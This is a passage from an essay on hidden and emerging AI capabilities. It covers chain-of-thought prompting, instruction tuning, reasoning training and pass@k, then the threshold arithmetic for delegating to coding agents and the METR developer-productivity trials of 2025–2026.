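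Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of 500 puzzles that behaved this way. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then fell, at different times for different puzzles, and the average followed a power law. But when they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most fragments of real text fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. This could mean that most predictions draw on several skills, but they admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

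Better evidence came three years later from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the loss on individual fragments of text in more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on each fragment typically stayed level, fell over a short interval and levelled off again. By assuming that all the drops had the same shape, the researchers could reproduce how quickly the average loss fell from the timing of the drops alone. When they used this timing to choose training data, the loss fell 11 percent faster.

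This supports the idea that a smooth average hides many local transitions, but it does not establish that each transition is one indivisible skill. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quantization model treats skills as independent, though some may build on others, and that researchers can identify the quanta only after training. In principle, one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This is much harder to estimate for fixing software bugs than for completing a repeated name, because fixing bugs probably combines many skills.

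### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In all these cases, researchers tested the model with ordinary inputs. A model may have an ability that such inputs fail to bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

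With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs could draw them after about 8,000 training steps, and others never could. The team then tried adding or subtracting the components for particular concepts, such as "blue", inside the model, which worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Prompting for a stronger blue than usual worked from about the same point. Neither method worked much earlier, which suggests that they were drawing out something the model had learned rather than supplying the answer.

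The gap can last indefinitely. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model still could not produce women wearing hats from an ordinary prompt after 2 million steps, although the researchers could make it do so by intervening inside the model. Park and colleagues found that the hidden ability appeared suddenly and that the model learned to connect prompts to it later, whereas in grokking the internal solution builds up gradually. The concepts they studied were very simple, though, and most of their data were artificial.

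### Different seeds, different abilities

Those five runs differed only in their random seed, as did Zhao and colleagues' addition models, some of which succeeded while others failed. The same team found an even sharper split among models trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, and the team then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagree. Most of the six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, having learned neither rule consistently.

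Luck also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned at widely varying times. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten runs at each size succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right answer also rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so pass/fail scoring did not create the jump.

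To test the cause, Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the last one that could not. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the main obstacle was learning which parts of the input to attend to.

Wang and colleagues, however, found that models learned the same fragment of text at about the same time in separate runs. Both results may be true if luck matters most for abilities barely within a model's reach. In that case, the newest abilities of the largest models would be the least predictable.

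### Evidence from larger models

Classic grokking needs a small set of examples and many passes through it, so we can infer little about frontier pretraining from its very long delays. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found no single moment at which the model began to generalise. The delays occurred at different times for different groups of data, and maths and coding took longer than common-sense questions.

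Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, point out that this study trained each checkpoint further before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the gains. Their own much smaller models mastered grammar first in phrases that had appeared word for word in the training data, and later in new phrases. They found this delay for five kinds of grammatical rule, after excluding a sixth that didn't show it.

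Abrupt learning does occur in larger models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows OLMo-2, another open model family, as it learns to compare two named things. All four models first relied on shortcuts based on how common the names were and where they appeared in the question. The 32-billion-parameter model switched to a correct method after about 400 billion tokens of text and the 13-billion one after about a trillion, but the two smaller models never did. Internal changes can also precede new abilities at this scale. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found an internal change about 49,000 training steps before a difficult ability appeared, but on easier tests it found no change that came first.

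It is therefore reasonable to expect frontier models to learn some things abruptly while their average loss falls smoothly, and to have some abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. The timings and thresholds from small models do not apply to them, and these experiments provide little evidence about the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The public never sees the checkpoints, so an ability that a model learned in 1 percent of its training run reaches users months later, as a difference between one release and the next.

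## Abilities that prompting, further training and tools bring out

In 2020, GPT-3 could already solve many school word problems that it seemed unable to solve, but hardly anyone knew how to get it to do so. Over the next few years, researchers found that a different prompt, a little more training or a few tools could make a model much more capable without repeating its expensive pretraining. Some of these methods brought out abilities the model clearly already had. For others, especially reinforcement learning, researchers still disagree about whether the model had the ability beforehand.

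### Writing out the steps

Before giving GPT-3 a new problem, people usually showed it examples containing only a question and its answer. Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. An ordinary example would ask how many are left and give only the answer, 16. In January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues added the steps to each example: 3 trays of 12 make 36 rolls, and 36 minus 20 leaves 16. Given eight such examples, large models also wrote out steps for new problems and got far more of them right.

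Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were not essential. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer.

| Model | Test | Worked examples | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | MultiArith | None | 3.3% | 19.0% |
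| Original GPT-3 | MultiArith | Eight | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| Later GPT-3 | MultiArith | None | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Later GPT-3 | GSM8K | None | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Later GPT-3 | GSM8K | Eight | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | GSM8K | Eight | 17.9% | 56.9% |

MultiArith consists of word problems that need several calculations, and GSM8K is a harder set. The last two rows come from Wei and colleagues and the rest from Kojima and colleagues.

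People usually quote the rise from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, but it doesn't show what the 2020 model could do, because it comes from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on data from as late as June 2021. The first two rows give results for the original GPT-3. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the same model's score rose from 8 to 44 percent when the examples included steps. The ability had been available for about a year and a half before Wei and colleagues published the method.

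The idea was not hard to think of. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell had published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but they treated it as an example for one task and did not test it across many. When Kojima and colleagues tried it on the later GPT-3, the model scored 72 percent on MultiArith, nearly as good as with their own prompt. The wording mattered, though. The model scored 57.5 percent with "Let's think" alone and 18.8 percent with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with no prompt.

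### Why the steps help

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it can do little calculation if it answers at once. Writing out the steps lets it do more computation and puts the intermediate results into the text, where it can use them for the next step.

Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for why writing out steps helps, using Google's LaMDA, which scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent with examples that included steps. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate results, it scored 6.4 percent. It scored 6.1 percent when the steps came after the answer, so the improvement did not come simply from the examples bringing out relevant knowledge. Asking for only an equation before the answer gave 5.4 percent, apparently because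 the model could not turn the word problems into equations without first working through them in words.

Results on easier problems suggest that GPT-3 already had the component skills but needed a way to use several in a row. Without writing out steps, the later version solved 91 percent of one-step problems but only 34 percent of the multi-step problems in MultiArith. With written steps, it solved 92 percent of the multi-step problems, while its score on one-step problems fell slightly.

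Writing out reasoning steps did not help smaller models. It lowered the GSM8K score of PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version from 4.9 to 4.1 percent, but raised that of the 62-billion version from 9.6 to 29.9 percent. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, also did slightly worse on MultiArith when Kojima and colleagues asked it to think step by step. Anyone who had tested the idea on GPT-2 would reasonably have dropped it, and might not have thought to try it again on GPT-3. Such gains are hard to foresee because a method can be useless on every existing model and then work on the next one.

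### Training models to follow instructions

A base model continues text, so when a user types a question, it may respond with similar questions. Instruction tuning changes this with relatively little further training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions. The company then trained a second model to predict which of several outputs people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards outputs that the second model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

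*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. A good prompt therefore recovered part of the gain from further training.

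People were judging whether an output did what they had asked, and the original GPT-3 often failed at that regardless of what it knew. Their preference for the small model therefore doesn't show that it knew more than the large one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022, bringing this improvement in following instructions to the public.

### Comparing the gains with larger training runs

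A better prompt and a better search tool are hard to compare when each improves scores on a different test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such improvements as equivalent increases in training computation. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the improved model and C′ is the computation a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement.

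The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9 percent on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9 percent without doing so. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about nine times as much training computation. Writing out steps therefore helped at least as much on this test as a ninefold increase in training computation. A developer that quadruples its training computation every year would take about 1.6 years to achieve that increase. Writing out steps requires no further training, but each answer can take up to ten times as much computation to produce.

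Other methods produced gains of similar size or larger:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on maths, factual and date questions; none on translation | About 0.1% of the original training |
| LATS, a harness that tries, tests and revises solutions | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much computation per answer |
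| Instruction tuning | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other language tests | About 0.3% of the original training |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and any extra training typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original run. But the team worked from other groups' published results and has little confidence in any single figure. A method that matches a ninefold increase in training computation on one test is also less useful than an actual ninefold increase, which would improve the model at nearly everything. When the team repeated the calculation on more recent models for the method of having a model write out its steps, they found smaller gains.

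The measure also fails when a model cannot do a task without the improvement. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware and had it plan and carry out chemical syntheses. There is no sensible way to estimate how much more training GPT-4 would have needed to do this without the hardware. Yet such improvements are the most likely to look like a jump, because the score beforehand is zero.

### Training on answers that a program can check

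By 2024 developers were training models to reason step by step, which users had been asking for in prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a maths or programming problem many times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to correct answers. People don't have to write the reasoning for the model. Models trained this way learn to break problems down and recheck their work. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

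Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on tests of difficult science and competition maths. Perhaps half of such a gain comes from the reasoning training, since reasoning models also do better when they answer immediately, and half from the extra computation they use for each answer.

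Willison (2025), in the annual review *2025*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks that most of that year's progress came from laboratories "chewing through the overhang of this new stage". Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. A user could have closed GPT-3's overhang with a sentence in the prompt, but only a developer with access to the model's parameters and a lot of computing power could close this one. It was also partly an overhang in computing power, because the new training used computation that developers had meant for pretraining.

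The benefits of reasoning models also took a while to become obvious. Early demonstrations showed them solving logic puzzles and counting the letters in "strawberry", which Willison had little use for. They became more useful when they used tools, because they could plan several steps, look at the results and change the plan. AI-assisted search, for example, had given questionable results, but by the end of 2025 Willison found it could handle complex research questions.

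### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's best answers more frequent, then the base model already had the ability and testers could have found it earlier. Testers can check this by giving the base model many attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. A model with a 1 percent success rate will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

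In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with and without reinforcement learning, using problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the models with reinforcement learning solved many more. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without it caught up and then solved more. On one maths benchmark, when both versions of a 32-billion-parameter model had 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the version with reinforcement learning.

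Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1 percent of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 60 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1 to 30 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92 to 50 percent. In one of the team's own training runs, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the score over 256 attempts steadily fell.

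Because a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program that has to pass a series of tests is very hard to guess. On the only two problems the team checked, the base model also assigned high probability to the solutions its trained counterpart wrote.

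Distillation, which means training a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so it had apparently learned something new from the stronger model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues with a method that improved models from three families both on one attempt and over 256. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The result refutes the idea that training that includes reinforcement learning can never extend the range of problems a model can solve. But some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, as in distillation, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement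 learning can do this alone.

The examples a model is trained on before reinforcement learning matter too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of ten sizes on puzzles. Training on solutions alone improved single-attempt scores at every size, but it improved scores over 16 attempts less as models got larger. Adding written reasoning to the solutions let larger models find a wider range of correct answers, especially on harder puzzles. Models with more pretraining also did better after this step, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

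I don't think the question has a single answer, because it depends on how many attempts are reasonable.

Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which a laboratory can easily check. If the task takes 100 decisions, the base model will succeed about once in 10^30 attempts, which is too rare for anyone to observe. Training that raises the success rate per decision to 99 percent would let the model finish the longer task 37 percent of the time, so the ability would be new in practice even though the base model already had a tiny chance of success.

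Yue and colleagues' result is therefore strongest for short problems and for the modest training runs they examined. They left open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and suggested that agents working with tools over many turns might learn things that the models they tested had not.

### How much remains unused

This history is the starting point for the argument that today's models have a large overhang. When GPT-3 came out, people did not know most of what it could do, and companies now put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. In three years people will probably know better ways to use today's models, even if nobody can describe those ways yet.

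The opposing argument is that developers have already made the easy gains. GPT-3 had almost no training in using its abilities, whereas recent models have had a great deal. When these models fail to fix a hard bug in an unfamiliar program, the cause often seems to be shallow reasoning that no prompt would correct.

Tests of harnesses give this second view some support. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared specialised coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI with METR's own, one of which just lets the model act, look at the result and act again. It measured time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Neither company's harness did better than METR's with the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Evaluators who had earlier put a lot of work into harnesses also seem to have gained less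 than they would have by waiting about six months for the next models.

Harnesses can still make a large difference elsewhere. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that they strongly affect performance, but the size of the effect depends on the baseline, and almost any harness looks impressive compared with a model that has no tools. Their data can't show how much room for improvement is left. On another benchmark, Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in a harness built for older models, possibly because detailed instructions that had helped weaker models got in its way. If so, a new model can perform below its ability when it runs in software designed for older ones.

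METR compared harnesses on software tasks with checkable results, a kind of work developers train models for heavily. The comparison is weak evidence about messier work such as running a shop, where models have had less training and people have spent less time on the tools. It also leaves out the gains from making many attempts at a task. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, even the best reinforcement learning method left single-attempt scores more than 40 percentage points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. Getting those gains in practice requires a reliable way to pick out the right answer and enough money to pay for all the wrong ones.

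A failed search for better methods is weak evidence that none exist. In 2021, a careful tester could have given GPT-3 eight ordinary worked examples, measured 8 percent on MultiArith and had no reason to suspect that 44 percent was possible. To allow for this with dangerous abilities, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, meaning that developers introduce protections before a model's measured ability reaches the level they consider hazardous.

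## Reliability thresholds and the coding agents of late 2025

People can know that an AI system has an ability, have good tools for drawing it out, and still be right not to use it because it fails too often to save them time. A small improvement in reliability can then make it worth using. This happened with coding agents between November 2025 and January 2026, when many programmers who had found them not worth the trouble began handing them most of their work.

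### When delegating starts to pay

Suppose a programmer can do a job alone in T minutes. Handing it to an agent takes c minutes, for writing the instructions and reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability s, and a failure costs another f minutes. On average, delegating takes c + (1 − s)f minutes, so it saves time when

c + (1 − s)f < T, or equivalently s > 1 − (T − c)/f.

The bookkeepers' threshold of 75 percent came from the same rule. For the programmer, let T be 60 minutes and c be 20. After a failure, the programmer spends 10 minutes undoing the agent's changes and an hour doing the job by hand, so f is 70. Delegating therefore saves time on average if the agent succeeds on more than 43 percent of attempts.

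Suppose the job takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability r, and any mistake ruins the result. The success rate is then r^50. The same compounding makes exact-match scores jump.

| Chance that each step is right | Success rate | Average time if delegated | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 85 minutes | 25 minutes slower |
| 97% | 22% | 75 minutes | 15 minutes slower |
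| 98% | 36% | 65 minutes | 5 minutes slower |
| 99% | 61% | 48 minutes | 12 minutes faster |
| 99.5% | 78% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes faster |

Working by hand remains faster for the programmer as the agent's error rate per step falls from 5 to 2 percent, but delegating is faster at 1 percent. A programmer who always picks the faster method therefore goes from never delegating this job to always delegating it.

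Many jobs can cross the threshold together. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that the longest job an agent can finish with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(r) steps. If the threshold is 43 percent for jobs of every length, the longest job worth delegating has 42 steps when r is 98 percent and 84 steps when r is 99 percent. If most of a programmer's jobs take 50 to 80 steps, those jobs would all become worth delegating when r rose from 98 to 99 percent.

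The threshold depends on the person and the job as well as the agent. If careful review raises c to 40 minutes, the agent has to succeed 71 percent of the time, and if it raises c to 55 minutes, 93 percent. Software that makes the agent's work easier to check could cut c to 10 minutes and lower the threshold to 29 percent without any change in the model.

The rule also assumes that the programmer notices every failure. If the programmer misses one failure in five during review, and each missed failure takes five hours to repair later, the average failure takes up 116 minutes instead of 70. The threshold then rises from 43 to 66 percent.

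### When mistakes are not independent

The formula r^n assumes that an agent is equally accurate at every step and never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, a 32-billion-parameter model answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

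Accuracy fell partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the team added more wrong totals to the record of earlier turns, the models did worse at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before answering were not. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Training a model to reason can therefore lengthen the jobs it can finish by much more than its single-step accuracy would suggest.

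Agents can also catch their own errors. If an agent gets 98 percent of steps right, and can find and repair half of its mistakes by running the project's tests, it does about as well as an agent that gets 99 percent right. In the programmer's example, that improvement alone would make delegating worthwhile.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent doing real software tasks has the same chance of failing in each minute of a job, measured by the time a human would need. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour jobs would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour jobs. It would reach 80 percent only on jobs of about 19 minutes, and 99 percent only on those under a minute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a somewhat wider gap, with task lengths four to six times shorter at 80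 percent success than at 50 percent.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later abandoned the constant rate and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a job proceeds. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose half of all jobs carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent. Agents would fail 37 percent of ten-minute jobs. Of the twenty-minute jobs still running after ten minutes, they would fail only 25 percent in the next ten, because most of the high-risk jobs would already have failed. The risk would appear to fall over time even though it is constant within each job.

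In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao found that the models were less accurate on the same first steps when they were asked to do twice as many steps. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason not to estimate an agent's success on a long job from its accuracy on short ones.

### When every part has to work

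A similar jump can occur when a job needs several different skills. To fix a bug, an agent has to find the relevant code, work out the cause, write the change and check that it works. Suppose it does three of these steps correctly 95 percent of the time each, and the fourth only 30 percent of the time. It will fix 26 percent of bugs. Raising the three stronger skills to 99 percent increases this to 29 percent, but raising the weak one to 95 percent instead increases it to 81 percent. People then credit the jump to the last improvement, although it also depended on all the earlier ones.

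*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that human intelligence may have arisen in the same way, only once each of several factors was good enough. This is speculation, and the essay says that nobody knows what the factors were or how close AI is to a similar threshold. Engineers building an agent can at least measure its separate skills, although they may not know in advance which ones a job requires.

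### From AutoGPT to the end of 2025

Agents first attracted wide attention in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself subtasks and work through them. Its demonstrations were striking, but it often got stuck. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and reports that the later model used tools better and was more likely to change course after a mistake instead of repeating it.

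Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's Codex followed. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he didn't use Claude Code every day at first because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster.

Andrej Karpathy was harsher in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, published on 17 October 2025. He said that "the models are not there" and that the industry was pretending otherwise. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot, and had found agents "not net useful" for it. For example, he had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

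His reasons match the terms of the delegation rule. The code was unusual, so agents often got it wrong. He knew exactly what he wanted, so writing it himself was quick. He also found it tedious to explain in English what he could convey to an autocomplete tool by typing a few letters in the right place. But he did use agents to rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he was still learning, because working alone would have been slower and he could check the result against tests and an older version.

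Karpathy also compared agents to self-driving cars, which he had worked on at Tesla. He described a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, and so on. A self-driving car needs many nines because a failure can kill someone. A coding agent whose failures waste 70 minutes can be worth using before it reaches 90 percent reliability, as long as somebody checks its work.

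In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and two versions of it for Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. With Opus 4.5, Willison found for the first time that Claude Code's initial result was generally right. His *2026 in LLMs (so far)* calls the November models "incremental improvements" that crossed "an invisible line".

Some accounts name the wrong OpenAI model as the November release. A remark Willison published on 4 January 2026 and Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) both name GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December. Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 arrived during the weeks when many people first noticed a change, so it may have contributed to what Codex users noticed.

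By late December Karpathy had reversed his position. In a post reproduced in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". By his own estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents, while in December agents wrote about 80 percent. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a later interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he could not remember when he had last corrected an agent.

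Others had similar stories. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and has an interest in promoting it, reported that it wrote all 259 code changes he submitted in 30 days, though some may have been only a few lines long. Fowler quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and only realised afterwards that it was his last.

In October Karpathy had said that agents could not yet do an employee's work, partly because they could not keep learning on the job or operate a computer properly. He expected solving such problems to take about a decade. Commenters on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* were still listing both problems as unsolved when he changed his mind about programming. His forecast could still be right, because an employee's job is broader than programming, but agents were able to take over most of his own coding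 before all of these problems were solved.

### Explaining the timing

The models had clearly improved. Claude Code and Codex became dependable for Willison in the same month, although competing companies made them and they used different software. Better models are a more likely explanation for the timing than a lucky update to one product.

In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months, also reports a jump, but dates it at least several weeks after Opus 4.5 became available in Claude Code. He suspects that a small change to the product produced a large gain, real or perceived.

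That is possible, because a harness can reduce review time and help a model catch its mistakes. However, METR found no advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop when both ran Opus 4.5 on software tasks with checkable results. Claude Code had also already been available for nine months without having this effect.

The delay could also have arisen without any change to the product, because people need many attempts to notice an improvement. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 36 to 61 percent and a programmer tries it on five jobs. The new agent has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding on at least three of them, but the old one had a 25 percent chance. Five jobs are too few to tell a better agent from a lucky run, and someone who delegates one or two substantial jobs a week would need a month or more to be fairly sure.

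The Christmas break also helped. Fowler points out that it gave people who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to experiment, and Willison describes many developers spending the holidays this way and putting the agents to work in January. If an agent takes ten hours to learn and saves 12 minutes per job, it takes 50 jobs just to make up the learning time. Spending those ten hours is much easier to justify in a quiet week than before a deadline.

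Imitation probably led more programmers to use coding agents. By the time Lambert wrote, there was an "incredible amount of hype" online, and Karpathy had called his own failure to get more out of the tools a "skill issue", which put pressure on other programmers to try them. Enthusiasm like this can spread a tool through a profession whether or not it saves time. It explains the first adopters less well, since several of them had used earlier agents for months and found them inadequate.

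Most plausibly, better models made delegation worthwhile for many everyday programming jobs, and the holidays and a few prominent posts led programmers to discover this within a few weeks of each other. In his December post, Karpathy attributed the gains he was missing to tools that had appeared over the previous year, which also suggests a build-up. A proper test would run the old and new models in the February and December versions of Claude Code on the same jobs.

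### Testimony and measurement

Most of this evidence is programmers' descriptions of their own work, and an earlier trial by METR showed how wrong such descriptions can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

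| Source | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer, but they wrongly believed AI was speeding them up. AI slowed them down, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

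The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. The developers could therefore do the work fairly quickly themselves but had to check the AI's code carefully, so the AI had to be very reliable for delegating to be worthwhile. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

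The trial used models from before November, so it does not contradict what people reported in December. But it is a good reason to distrust claims about speed that are based on how fast the work felt. It gives less reason to doubt other claims. Karpathy, for example, is unlikely to be wrong about whether he or an agent wrote most of his code, and he says the main benefit is being able to take on more projects, rather than finishing them sooner.

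In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who were also in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out zero effect. The trial began in August 2025 and METR reported only overall figures, so the results cannot show whether anything changed in November.

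METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some jobs out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and another finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

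The developers' reluctance is evidence that they valued the agents, since they were turning down paid work on jobs they had chosen. It is weaker evidence that the agents saved time. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse, and the developers in the first trial had also believed in tools that slowed them down.

Timing one job at a time also misses the new practice of starting several agents and checking on each in turn. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated that the same work would have taken an experienced engineer between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged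 between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because people give agents tasks that suit the agents, and some of that work has little value. In a small sample of one staff member's code changes, tasks that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47 percent of the estimated time.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026) tried to allow for this by asking about the value of people's work rather than its speed. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgements in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The March 2025 figure is somewhat doubtful because the trial that covered the same spring found a slowdown, though among different people. Also, only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey's sample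 was far from random.

Together, these results make it likely that agents were saving many programmers time by early 2026, but not that they had made anyone ten times as productive. METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated.

### The sceptics

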